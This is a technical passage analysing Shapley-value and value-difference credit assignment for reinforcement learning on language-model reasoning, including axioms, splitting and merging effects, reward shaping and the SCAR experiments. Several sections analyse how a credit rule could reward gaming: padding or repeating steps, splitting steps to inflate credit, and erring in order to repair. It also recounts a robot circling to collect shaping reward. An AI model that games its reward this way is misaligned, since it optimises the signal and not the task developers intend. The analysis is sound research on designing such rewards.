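The Shapley value averages each step's credit over two orders. In the order written, the error loses 0.4 and the repair recovers it. The other order, which has equal weight, puts the repair before the error it corrects, so the error does no harm and both steps get zero credit.

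With own-share weighting, where each step's update uses only its own share, both rules correctly make the slip less likely and, in a context that already contains the slip, make the repair more likely. The Shapley value halves only some shares, so a developer can't remove the difference between the rules by doubling the size of the updates. A slip that costs 0.3 and stays unrepaired keeps its full −0.3, a larger penalty than the −0.2 given to the slip that cost 0.4 and was later repaired.

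A model can also reduce the blame for a slip without fixing it. Suppose the second line restates the wrong result, and the chance of success is 0.2 with either line or both. The two lines are then interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives each −0.2. The original slip therefore gets −0.2 whether the model repairs or repeats it, but −0.4 if the model moves on to something irrelevant. Ten statements of the same falsehood would get −0.04 each. Value differences give the first statement −0.4 in every case and the repetitions zero. Equal blame is reasonable for marking a finished solution, where both lines are equally false, but it is a poor guide for training, because only the first line lowered the chance of success when the model wrote it.

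Rewarding repairs might teach a model to make mistakes in order to fix them. Under the Shapley value and value differences, an error and its repair earn zero credit in total. Leave-one-out does not penalize the error, because the answer would have been just as good without it, but still rewards the repair. If a developer used leave-one-out scores with reward-to-go, the error would get a multiplier of 0.4, so training would encourage it.

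### What an interaction index reports

A single number per step hides all of this. An equation with a share of 0.5 might have contributed 0.5 alone, or nothing without its partners. Interaction indices report numbers for groups of steps as well. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived the standard one from linearity, dummy, symmetry and a recursive axiom. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function*, write it in terms of dividends:

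I(S) = Σ c(R) / (|R| − |S| + 1), summed over every R that contains S

For a single step this is the Shapley value. For a pair, the recursive axiom makes it one step's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. In the ticket chain, the first solution has a Shapley value of 0 if the repetition is always there and 0.45 if the model never repeats it, so the interaction between the two solutions is −0.45.

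These numbers don't add up to the reward. If three steps are all necessary for a reward of 1, each pair gets an interaction of 1/2, so the pairs alone total 1.5. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposed an alternative that does add up. The user chooses the largest group size to report, say two. Each single step then gets its own dividend. To score a pair, the method draws random orders of all the steps, measures the pair's interaction given the steps that come before both members, and averages the results. With three necessary steps, each pair gets 1/3 and each single step gets zero.

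Their paper applied the index to a network that scores film reviews. In the line "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", an interaction that captured the negation amounted to 0.778 of the total change in the score. Separate scores for each word would not show that the negation reversed the meaning of the word it modified.

The axioms don't settle which index to use. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, point out that linearity, symmetry, dummy and budget balance, which leave only the Shapley value for single steps, allow many indices once groups have scores too. Dhamdhere and colleagues get a unique answer by adding an axiom that keeps the value of large groups out of the scores of groups below the chosen size. Tsai and colleagues object that this loads too much onto the largest groups reported. They choose the scores that best reproduce the whole table of coalition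 values, in a weighted regression that must match the empty and the full coalition exactly. The ticket chain gets these scores:

| Index | Steps 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roubens and Grabisch | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.45 | 0.75 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.45 | 0.9 |

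All three indices show that the equation complements each solution and that the solutions are substitutes for each other. But the indices can differ in more than size. If any two of three steps are enough for the right answer, the Roubens and Grabisch index gives every pair zero, while Shapley-Taylor gives every pair 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues find the zero misleading. It is the average of +1, when the third step is missing and both of the others are required, and −1, when the third step is present and either of the others is enough. A developer who read the zero as "these steps don't interact" would be wrong in both cases.

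### Why the report doesn't decide who gets paid

A training update has one multiplier for each token and none for a pair of steps, so a pair's score must still be divided between its members. Dividing it equally gives the Shapley value. Under Shapley-Taylor, the equation gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5 and each solution gets 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2, and Faith-Shap gives the same result. The results agree because, if an index satisfies the four axioms for groups, giving each member half of every pair's score produces shares that satisfy Shapley's four axioms, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

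Giving each pair's Shapley-Taylor score to its later member credits the three steps with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, whereas their value differences are 0.3, 0.6 and 0. The index spreads the dividend of all three steps over the three pairs, which lowers step 2's credit for part of a loss that arises only when step 3 is added.

This can be repaired, because *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) observes that Shapley-Taylor scores still add up to the total if the average uses any other distribution over orders. With only the written order, the single steps keep 0.3 each, the equation has an interaction of 0.3 with each solution, and the two solutions have an interaction of −0.6 with each other. Assigning each interaction to the later step now gives exactly the value differences and explains them. The repeated solution gets zero because it is worth 0.3 alone,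 gains 0.3 from the equation and loses 0.6 for duplicating the first solution. This breakdown is useful for diagnosing a redundant line, but it requires evaluating coalitions, such as step 3 alone, that aren't needed to compute value differences.

Reporting scores for larger groups doesn't help divide the credit either. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens prove that the scores for all groups can be calculated from the coalition values, and the coalition values from the scores. A complete set of scores therefore contains the same information as the original table of coalition values, which is the starting point for both the Shapley value and value differences.

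### Cutting a step in two

So far the steps have been fixed, but a model chooses how to divide its text into steps. Suppose a chain has n steps, all necessary, and is worth 1 if complete and 0 otherwise. Each step's Shapley share is 1/n. If the model writes one step as two lines, both necessary, there are n + 1 players and the two lines together receive 2/(n + 1). In a chain of four steps, this raises that step's share from 0.25 to 0.4 and lowers each of the others from 0.25 to 0.2. Writing the step as ten necessary lines would raise its share to 10/13, or about 0.77, without adding any reasoning.

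This is because a step that is useless until complete contributes only when its last part arrives in the imagined order, which tends to be later the more parts it has. Arriving later raises a step's credit when the other steps are complements and lowers it when they are substitutes. For example, if either A or B alone solves the problem, each gets 1/2 of the reward. If A is split into two lines that are useless separately, A's total falls to 1/3, because B now gets the reward unless both of A's lines come before it.

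When money is divided by Shapley value, a participant can gain by splitting into two. In an example by Besner, three investors pool their deposits to earn a bonus. When the largest investor splits into two firms with the same total deposit, that investor's Shapley payoff rises from 1.167 million to 1.234 million, and the others fall from 0.917 million to 0.883 million each. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in methods for paying suppliers of training data, and called it a shell company attack. They prove that a supplier gains on average by splitting whenever the benefit of additional data shrinks at a slowing rate, as on a learning curve that levels off.

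Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, show that the problem isn't specific to the Shapley value. They call a rule splitting-proof if no player ever gains by dividing into several, and merging-proof if no group ever gains by combining into one. No rule that satisfies budget balance and ignores the players' names can be both. For example, necessary steps are interchangeable, so two of them get 1/2 each and three get 1/3 each. Splitting one of two necessary steps in half therefore raises its total from 1/2 to 2/3. This uses only symmetry and budget balance, so it applies to equal division as much as to the Shapley value. Knudsen and Østerdal also recall the reverse effect, which John Harsanyi described in bargaining, where two parties who merge into one tend to weaken their position.

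Whether players gain or lose by merging isn't always easy to predict. Knudsen and Østerdal give an example with four interchangeable players whose contributions grow as the coalition grows. Single players are worth 1, pairs 3, triples 6 and all four 9. Each player gets 2.25, but two who merge get 4.67 together instead of 4.5. Each of these players is useful alone, so merging two of them is different from joining two halves of one necessary step.

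Value differences give up symmetry, but the model can't inflate a passage's total by adding line breaks, since the total is the same however the passage is divided into steps. The division can still affect training. If the error and its repair fall into one step, that step's value difference is zero, and own-share weighting neither discourages the error nor encourages the repair. If they fall into separate steps, those steps get −0.4 and +0.4.

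### Writing the same thing twice

Copying a step works in the opposite way to cutting it. When a step has several copies, whichever copy comes first contributes all the content, and the later copies add nothing.

In the ticket chain, writing the solution twice lowers its total Shapley share from 0.45 to 0.4, because its content now tends to come before the equation that makes it useful.

The opposite happens when steps can substitute for one another. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) show that players can manipulate the Shapley value by copying themselves in games where a player's contribution never rises as the coalition grows. If two different solutions are each sufficient, each gets 1/2, but writing the first one twice gives its two copies a combined 2/3.

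Han and colleagues ask whether a player gains in total, which is the right question about a firm or a data supplier. But training with own-share weighting never compares the two solutions' combined share with 0.45. The update for the repeated line uses only that line's share of 0.2, so it makes the repetition more likely even though copying lowered the total. Further copies weaken this effect without removing it, and four solutions would still get 0.09 each. Value differences give every repetition zero. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models really pad their reasoning this way.

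A method that looks for useless steps would also miss the repetition. Li and colleagues describe how SSVPO, the training method that reorders steps into alternative chains, shortens responses by identifying steps with zero credit. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a redundant step has zero credit only if it adds nothing to any coalition of other steps, which is a much stricter test than adding nothing to the chain the model wrote.

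The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, handles this case better. It gives the two solutions 0.225 each, and their total of 0.45 is what a single solution gets. Han and colleagues list the property behind this as 2-efficiency: merging two players leaves their combined payoff unchanged. But the equation gets 0.525, so the shares add up to 0.975 when there is only 0.9 to divide. The property also covers only splits into two. If one of two necessary steps is split into three necessary lines, its Banzhaf total falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

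### Sprumont's theorem

Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, proved that for goods in whole units, only the Aumann-Shapley rule satisfies additivity, dummy and immunity to splitting and merging, an axiom Sprumont calls No Merging or Splitting. The rule treats every unit as a separate player, computes the Shapley value of that larger game and charges each customer the sum of the values of the units they ordered.

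Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, state the axiom for a more general setting. A customer may pose as several customers whose orders add up to the original order, and the cost depends only on that sum. The axiom requires that the new customers pay in total what the original one paid, and that everyone else's payment stay the same. The second requirement prevents side deals. In one of their examples, a split leaves the splitter's bill at 4 but lowers another customer's from 2 to 1, so the splitter could demand part of that saving in return for splitting.

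The cubic cost function shows what the axiom excludes. Two players demand 1 and 3 units at a total cost of 4³ = 64. If player 2 poses as three players who demand 1 unit each, every symmetric rule charges each of the four identical players 16.

| Rule | Player 2's bill as one player | As three players | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | 48 | 48 | Nobody |
| Shapley-Shubik | 45 | 48 | Three small players who merge |
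| Serial | 60 | 48 | A large player who splits |

Only one method survives, roughly because the axiom reduces the problem to an ordinary coalition game. If every customer is split into customers who each want a single unit, nobody's total changes, and each new customer is simply in or out. Bahel and Trudeau note that changing one's name counts as a trivial split, so customers in interchangeable positions must also pay the same. Additivity and dummy then lead to the Shapley value of the game among units, as in the original uniqueness proof, and adding up the charges for each customer's units gives the Aumann-Shapley bill. Sun and Sundararajan explain that the result approaches the continuous Aumann-Shapley rule as the units shrink, because random orders of many small units stay close to the path on which all quantities grow in proportion. *Monotonicity and the Aumann‐Shapley cost-sharing method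 in the discrete case* (2014) derives the same method from No Merging or Splitting and a monotonicity axiom, much as Young had done for the Shapley value.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Knudsen and Østerdal. Their rules use only a table of coalition values, which doesn't record how many units each player has. Sprumont's method also uses these quantities, so it can charge a player with three units more than a player with one, even if the two affect every coalition in the same way.

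### Tokens as units

A developer could compute a Shapley share for every token, the natural unit of text, and add up the shares within each step. Moving the boundaries between steps would then never change the credit of a passage. Sprumont's theorem doesn't quite justify this method, because it applies only when the parts of a split order are perfect substitutes, and the two halves of an equation are not.

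The theorem of Lee and colleagues comes closer. It concerns a dataset divided among suppliers, and the data points can affect the result in any way. Their new axiom, faithfulness, requires a group's value to stay the same however the remaining data are grouped. Together with group versions of the Shapley axioms, it leaves only one method, which adds up the Shapley values of a group's individual data points. Their symmetry axiom compares only groups of the same size, so the method avoids the conflict between symmetry and splitting.

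If each reasoning step is useless until its last token is in place, every dividend belongs to a set of complete steps. Dividing each dividend equally among the tokens in those steps gives each step a share proportional to its length. The summed token shares are therefore a weighted Shapley value with lengths as weights. The fourth row of the earlier table shows this for the ticket chain, where the equation gets 0.55 because it is twice as long as each solution.

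Adding line breaks no longer raises a step's share of the reward, but adding words can. Two necessary steps of 20 tokens each get half the reward each. If the model rewrites one of them in 60 tokens, all of them necessary, its share rises to three quarters. A necessary step of 5 tokens next to one of 500 gets about 1%, even though the answer fails without it. Filler still gets nothing, by the dummy axiom, but the method rewards needlessly long ways of saying something necessary.

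Among substitutes, length has the opposite effect. If a solution of 10 tokens and a solution of 90 tokens are each sufficient, the short one gets 0.9 and the long one 0.1, because a random ordering of the tokens usually completes the short one first. Dividing each step's share by its number of tokens therefore doesn't correct for length in general. It equalizes the credit per token among necessary steps, but gives each token of the short solution 81 times the credit of each token of the long one.

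Real tokens are more complicated than this, since a model can often guess a missing word but not a missing digit. Their shares would also be hard to estimate. Lee and colleagues have a fast algorithm for large datasets, but its guarantee assumes that removing one item from a set of s items changes the result by at most a constant divided by s. That is plausible for one photograph among a million, but one wrong digit in a derivation can turn a reward of 1 into 0, however long the derivation is.

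## Does a fair division leave the goal of training unchanged?

A developer who divides the outcome reward among steps still wants a model that gets more answers right. The division could change the objective, so that the model with the highest total of shares isn't the one with the most right answers. It could also leave the objective unchanged but send the updates in the wrong direction, because the objective depends only on the sum of the shares in each response, while an update depends on which share multiplies which step. The published guarantees for Shapley shares are based on the sums, so they cover less of training than their wording suggests.

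### Extra rewards that cancel

Extra rewards have often backfired in reinforcement learning. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts the case of a bicycle-riding robot that earned rewards for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on every lap without reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent the change in potential at each move:

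F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount on later rewards, which is usually 1 for text. A full circle then earns nothing, because the gains on one half cancel the losses on the other. From any state s, the remaining extra rewards add up to −Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes next, so the best action stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

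Forbes and colleagues add a condition for tasks that end, such as writing a response. In these tasks, the extra rewards total Φ(end) − Φ(start), where Φ is the potential. The agent can influence where it ends, so these rewards can change which policy is optimal. In 2017, Marek Grześ set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, which restored the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

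Value differences meet this condition. If the potential is the expected value V, each step before the last earns exactly the change in potential. The last step earns R − Vₙ₋₁, which is the original reward R plus a change in potential from Vₙ₋₁ to zero. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential. V changes as the model learns, but each update uses the current policy's values, which are fixed for that update.

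For language models, the requirement that the potential end at zero is nearly the only real constraint on potential-based rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) describes these as rewards whose total depends only on where a path starts, where it ends and how long it is. That restricts the rewards in a maze, where many routes lead to the same square. In text, however, the state is everything written so far, and only one route leads to it. Any score that a judge gives a step from the text so far is therefore a change in a potential equal to the running total of the scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 have the required form, but their running total ends at 2.8 instead of zero. The objective stays unchanged if the extra rewards add up to the same amount for every finished response to a problem. Budget balance ensures this when the developer replaces the outcome reward with shares.

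### What SCAR's theorem proves

SCAR, a method from Cao and colleagues, trains a policy on Shapley shares. They prove that a policy is optimal under the shares if and only if it is optimal under the original reward. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) restates the result.

The proof begins with potential-based shaping and sets out to show that the shares differ from the original reward by a change in potential. But it never names a potential. Instead it adds up the rewards over a whole response. SCAR divides a fraction α of the reward R among the steps and leaves the rest at the end, so the new total is

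original total + α Σ φᵢ − αR

Shapley shares add up to R, so the last two terms cancel. The total reward for each response and the expected total for each policy are therefore unchanged, so the optimal policies stay the same.

This proves the theorem, but it isn't potential-based shaping. In the ticket chain, the line that solves the equation has a Shapley share of 0.45 if the response stops there and 0.2 if the model later repeats the solution. The text through that line is identical in both cases, so any potential that depends only on the text so far would change by the same amount.

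The proof uses only the budget balance axiom, not dummy, symmetry or additivity, so it holds for any rule whose shares add up to the reward. For example, a rule could assign 1,000 to the first word of every right answer and −999 to the last, for a total reward of 1. Cao and colleagues compare SCAR with a method they call Uniform, which spreads the reward evenly over all tokens. Their theorem also covers Uniform, so it is no reason to prefer the Shapley value.

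*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced *return equivalence* for tasks with delayed rewards. Two versions of a task are strictly return-equivalent if every episode has the same expected total reward in both, under every policy. They then have the same optimal policies, however the reward is spread over time. Under this definition, a reward can depend on more than the current state, so Shapley shares can be covered too. Potential-based shaping is a special case, once a constant is subtracted from the potential.

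Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat return equivalence as a minimum requirement. To speed up learning, they also want the expected future reward to be zero at every point. They prove that the only rewards that achieve this are the differences between consecutive action values, which for text are the value differences.

### From the objective to the update

An update doesn't use the objective directly. Write gₜ for ∇ log π of step t given the text before it, the direction that makes step t more likely. If the shares add up to R, the true gradient is

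∇J = E[ R Σₜ gₜ ] = Σₜ Σₖ E[ φₖ gₜ ]

The double sum pairs every share with every step. Using the full return keeps all the pairs, so the goal of training stays the same, but only because the division has no effect on the update.

Reward-to-go drops the pairs in which the share φₖ belongs to an earlier step than the gradient gₜ (k < t). Dropping them doesn't change the average gradient if φₖ was already fixed when the model wrote step t. The average of gₜ is zero, because making some continuations more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount, and multiplying gₜ by a fixed number keeps the average at zero. Value differences are fixed in time because each one depends only on the text up to its own step.

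The Shapley shares in SCAR change the goal of training. The method scores the finished response with various parts blanked out, so what the model writes at step t can change the share of an earlier step k. The term E[φₖ gₜ] then contains the part of step t's effect that the rule credits to step k. Cao and colleagues train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that credits each token only with the rewards from that token onwards, so their updates drop these terms.

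Forbes and colleagues state the same condition explicitly for extra rewards in general. Their guarantee holds only if the rewards are "future-agnostic", and they warn that it can't cover most "empowerment" rewards, which measure how much an agent's actions can affect its future states.

### A share that prefers the worse step

A constructed example shows that the error can reverse a preference. A model has written step 1, which begins one method, and has one more step to write. Option A completes that method but is useless by itself. Option B starts a different method and would be worth 0.8 alone but only 0.5 after step 1. A scorer gives 0 to the empty response and 0.5 to step 1 alone.

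| Last step | Value alone | Value with step 1 | Share of step 1 | Share of last step | Value difference of last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

A leads to a reward of 1 and B to 0.5, yet B has the larger Shapley share. All of B's share comes from the imagined order in which the last step arrives before step 1, where B looks much better than A. But the model can no longer choose that order, because it has already written step 1.

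No steps follow the last one, so reward-to-go and own-share weighting give it the same multiplier. Suppose the model writes A with probability p and B otherwise, and a single parameter controls the log-odds of A. The true gradient for this choice is p(1 − p) × (1 − 0.5), or 0.5 p(1 − p). The last step's shares give p(1 − p) × (0.25 − 0.4), or −0.15 p(1 − p). The missing 0.65 p(1 − p) is in step 1's share, which is 0.75 when A follows and 0.1 when B follows. If training continues this way, the model ends up always writing B and earns half the reward it could.

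SCAR's theorem holds throughout. A still has the higher total, so always writing A is optimal under both the shares and the original reward, but the updates move the policy away from it. Subtracting the state's average reward doesn't help, because it lowers both multipliers by the same amount.

Leaving part of the reward at the end helps if that part is large enough. Cao and colleagues set α to 1 for summarization and to 0.8 for their other two tasks. With α = 0.8, the last step's multiplier is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40 for A and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42 for B, so B still wins. In this example, A wins only if α is below about 0.77.

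Such reversals require a strong interaction between the steps. With two steps, the last step's Shapley share ranks the options by the average of their value alone and their value with step 1, although only their value with step 1 should count. The ranking of two options is wrong only if their values alone differ by more than their values with step 1, and in the opposite direction. Nobody has measured how often this happens in SCAR's training, and we can't infer it from the example.

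An earlier shaping method had a similar fault. According to Forbes and colleagues, Harutyunyan and others proposed a way to turn ordinary reward functions into potential-based ones in 2015. In 2022, Behboudian and others proved that the method preserved the best choice for the first action of an episode but not necessarily for later ones. The same pattern appears when hindsight shares are used with reward-to-go, because the first step is multiplied by the whole total and only later steps lose part of it. Behboudian and others proposed shrinking the extra reward to zero during training. Doing this in SCAR would also remove the bias, but it would remove any benefit of the shares too.

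Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoided hindsight for a related reason. They considered redistributing the reward with integrated gradients, which is another name for the Aumann-Shapley rule, but preferred differences between consecutive predictions. Integrated gradients uses information from later in the sequence to credit an earlier step, and they expected the resulting rewards to vary a lot.

When the number of steps is fixed, dividing the reward equally among them can't reverse a preference, but reward-to-go still distorts training by giving later steps less weight. Reward-to-go credits each step with its own share plus the shares of all later steps, so in a response of n steps, the update for step t is multiplied by (n − t + 1)/n of the reward. In a 20-step response, the first step's update is multiplied by the full reward and the last step's by a twentieth of it.

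### When each step uses only its own share

Own-share weighting multiplies each step's gradient only by that step's share. When the shares are value differences, this is the policy gradient formula, since a step's value difference is its advantage. The update is therefore unbiased if the values are exact.

Return equivalence doesn't guarantee that other rules leave the goal of training unchanged. Leaving the whole reward on the last step satisfies budget balance, but under own-share weighting every other step then has a multiplier of zero and gets no training signal. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that their learning algorithms remain valid for redistributions that aren't optimal, because the optimal policies don't change. This argument holds for the variants that add the expected future rewards back in, but fails for one policy-gradient variant that uses the redistributed reward alone.

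Own-share weighting can change the training objective. Under equal division, each step gets R/n, and if the model decides how many steps to write, the expected update is the gradient of E[R/n], the expected reward per step. A four-step solution that is right 90% of the time averages 0.225 per step, while a two-step guess that is right half the time averages 0.25. Training would therefore favour the guess, even though the shares in every response add up to its outcome reward.

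With estimated values, reward-to-go has an advantage over own-share weighting. Let V̂ be any estimate based on the text so far. The estimated value differences from step t onwards add up to

R − V̂ₜ₋₁

The estimates after step t cancel, and V̂ₜ₋₁ doesn't depend on what the model writes at step t, so the update is unbiased however inaccurate V̂ₜ₋₁ is. Under own-share weighting, the multiplier is V̂ₜ − V̂ₜ₋₁, so errors in V̂ₜ directly affect the update.

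This matters for the method of Ielanskyi and colleagues, which estimates values from the probability of a reference solution. Suppose a model switches to a different but equally good method, so that its true chance of success stays at 0.6 while the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Own-share weighting punishes the switch by 0.4. With reward-to-go the multiplier is R − 0.6, which averages zero. The price is more noise, because R also reflects everything that happens later. (Their algorithm normalizes the differences once the chain is complete, which can make a share depend on later text and so weaken this protection.)

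### When interactions average out

There is one case in which the choice of sharing rule makes no difference to the expected update. The derivation below is not taken from the cited papers. Suppose the steps are independent, meaning that what the model writes in one step doesn't affect the probabilities in any other, and let the baseline be fresh samples from the same policy. The value of a coalition is then the expected reward given the steps in it, and the dividend of steps 1 and 2 is

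c = E[R | 1, 2] − E[R | 1] − E[R | 2] + E[R]

If we hold step 1 fixed and average over step 2, the first term becomes E[R | 1] and the third becomes E[R], so the terms cancel and the average is zero. The dividend of a larger coalition also averages to zero when we fix one member and vary the others.

The gradient of step 1 depends only on step 1, so a dividend that step 1 shares with other steps adds nothing to its expected update, whatever fraction of it step 1 receives. Only the dividend of step 1 alone contributes, and the dummy, additivity and budget balance axioms require the rule to give all of it to step 1. The Shapley value, value differences and the rule that gives everything to the first member therefore all produce the true gradient, whether steps are weighted by reward-to-go or by their own shares.

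The goal of training is unchanged in the two-step problem, where the answer is right only if both steps are. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the Shapley share of step 1 is ½(x₁ − p₁)(x₂ + p₂), where x is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over step 2, this is (x₁ − p₁)p₂. The probability of a right answer is p₁p₂, so a small rise in p₁ increases it by p₂ times that rise, which matches the factor of p₂ in the averaged share.

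The rules still differ in how noisy their updates are. The table gives the average squared multiplier when both success rates are 0.5 and the coalition values are exact. The expected update is the same in every row, so a larger number means more noise.

| Multiplier | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full return, minus the average reward | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| Value differences, own share | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
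| Shapley value, own share | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.156 |
| Own dividend only | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

The Shapley value does better than value differences here, because splitting a noisy term equally gives a smaller sum of squares than giving all of it to one step. This is a reasonable argument for equal splitting that doesn't depend on fairness. But the method in the best row violates budget balance, because it credits each step only with what it contributes alone and discards the interaction. When both steps are right, it distributes only 0.5 of the available 0.75. Budget balance, the axiom that protects the objective, therefore adds noise to the update in this case.

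### What another baseline does to the gradient

The cancellation fails if the replacement steps come from anywhere else. If they are right with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the Shapley share of step 1 is ½(x₁ − q₁)(x₂ + q₂), which averages to ½(x₁ − q₁)(p₂ + q₂) over step 2. Own-share weighting therefore gives a rise in p₁ a weight of ½(p₂ + q₂), but the correct weight is p₂. Value differences measured against the same baseline give step 1 a weight of q₂ and step 2 the correct weight of p₁.

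The next table shows the calculation for a model with success rates of 0.8 on step 1 and 0.5 on step 2, using the invented baselines from the earlier comparison. The true weights are 0.5 for step 1 and 0.8 for step 2.

| Baseline | q₁ and q₂ | Shapley weights | Value-difference weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current model | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Blank text | 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.4 | 0 and 0.8 |
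| The model before training | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.8 |
| A strong solver | 1 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.8 |

With blank text, the Shapley value halves both weights, which only slows training, while value differences give step 1 no training signal. With a strong solver, value differences put more weight on step 1 than on step 2, although improving step 2 would help more.

Even though all the Shapley weights are positive, training may not improve both steps, because all steps share the parameters of one model and improving one can make another worse. As an extreme case, suppose the two success rates always add up to 1. The model is right most often, 25% of the time, when both rates are 0.5. With baseline rates of 0.1 and 0.7, training with Shapley shares and own-share weighting settles at success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, where both weights are 0.45 and the model is right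 only 16% of the time.

A developer may deliberately choose a different gradient, for example to make progress on problems where the model's own chance of success barely changes. This is the argument for measuring progress with another solver, but it depends on faster learning, and policy invariance does not support it.

### The gradient lemma for counterfactual Shapley values

The most direct claim about updates comes from Li and colleagues in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, the work that replaces an agent's actions with those of a baseline policy. Their Lemma 3.5 states that, for any baseline policy,

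E[ Σₜ φₜ gₜ ] = E[ Y Σₜ gₜ ]

where Y is the total reward. The left side is own-share weighting and the right side is the true gradient, so the lemma would settle the matter for Shapley shares.

The proof in the appendix covers less. It begins with budget balance: the shares add up to Y − Y¹, where Y¹ is the outcome when the baseline policy takes every action. It then shows that Y¹ contributes nothing to the gradient. Those actions are fresh samples, so they carry no information about the action the agent actually took. This step is correct for any baseline policy, but it proves that

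E[ (Σₖ φₖ)(Σₜ gₜ) ] = E[ Y Σₜ gₜ ]

This is the full return, in which every share multiplies every step's gradient. The lemma as stated also requires the products of one step's share with another step's gradient to average out, and the proof doesn't show that they do. The proof therefore covers the full return with any freshly sampled baseline, but not own-share weighting. It also doesn't cover the version of PPO that Li and colleagues train with, which estimates an action's advantage from its share and the shares of later actions.

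The products don't always average out, even when the policy serves as its own baseline. The following check applies the paper's own replacement procedure to two steps, but the calculation isn't in the paper. If only step 2 is replaced, the reward changes by the value difference of step 2. If step 1 is replaced as well, the original step 2 survives only when the new step 1 happens to match the old one, which has probability π(x₁). Otherwise the policy writes a new step 2. Averaging the two orders gives

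φ₂ = ½ (1 + π(x₁)) × (value difference of step 2)

If the right first step has a probability of 0.5, the second step after it gets only three quarters of its proper weight. A full sentence of reasoning almost never recurs word for word, so in text the first step's probability is close to zero and the factor is close to a half. In a longer chain, the shares become the permission value, which splits each step's value difference equally among that step and all the earlier ones. Step t then learns at 1/t of the proper speed, whether it is weighted by its own share or by reward-to-go. The shares still rank the options for each step correctly on average, unlike in the example with A and B, but the tenth step has only a tenth of its proper influence on parameters it shares with the first.

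According to Theorem 3.7 in the same paper, maximizing the expected sum of the shares is equivalent to maximizing the expected reward. This needs a qualification when the policy is its own baseline, as in all of the paper's training. Y and Y¹ then have the same distribution, so the expected sum of the shares is zero for every policy, and every policy maximizes it. The proof does not account for the fact that changing the policy also changes the fresh actions that produce Y¹. The equivalence holds if the developer keeps the baseline fixed during each update, because the sum then measures the improvement over the policy before the update. Ordinary training likewise treats the average reward as a fixed number computed beforehand.

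## Do models trained with Shapley shares do better?

The theory doesn't guarantee that Shapley shares improve training, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Researchers have tried them in four methods, SCAR, OSPO, φ-PPO and SSVPO, and each beat most of the methods its developers compared it with. But only SSVPO deals with mathematical reasoning, and no experiment compares Shapley shares with value differences with everything else the same.

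### Reviews, summaries and instructions

SCAR suits tasks where a reward model scores the text itself, because SCAR values part of a response by blanking out the rest. Each unit's share becomes a reward at the end of that unit, which can be a token, a phrase or a sentence. PPO updates the model from these rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

In one example, the model continues a film review with a sentence that ends in "moving story". SCAR gives "moving" a share of 4.0 and the earlier phrase "disturbing to sit through" negative shares. A rival method, which divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, gives much of the credit to the final full stop and can never give negative shares.

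Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with that method and with two simpler ones, one that puts the whole reward at the end and one that spreads it evenly over all tokens. Every method used PPO with the same settings and starting model, and they averaged the results over five random seeds.

| Task | Model | Reward at the end | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
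| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These numbers are the reward models' own scores on test data, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows. The differences were smaller when other language models judged the outputs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, SCAR's summaries won 61.2% of comparisons against the model given its reward at the end, although SCAR's reward was 2.7 times as high. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, SCAR's responses to instructions won 56.3%. Against the attention-based method, SCAR won 60.3% of comparisons for summaries and 54.9% for instructions.

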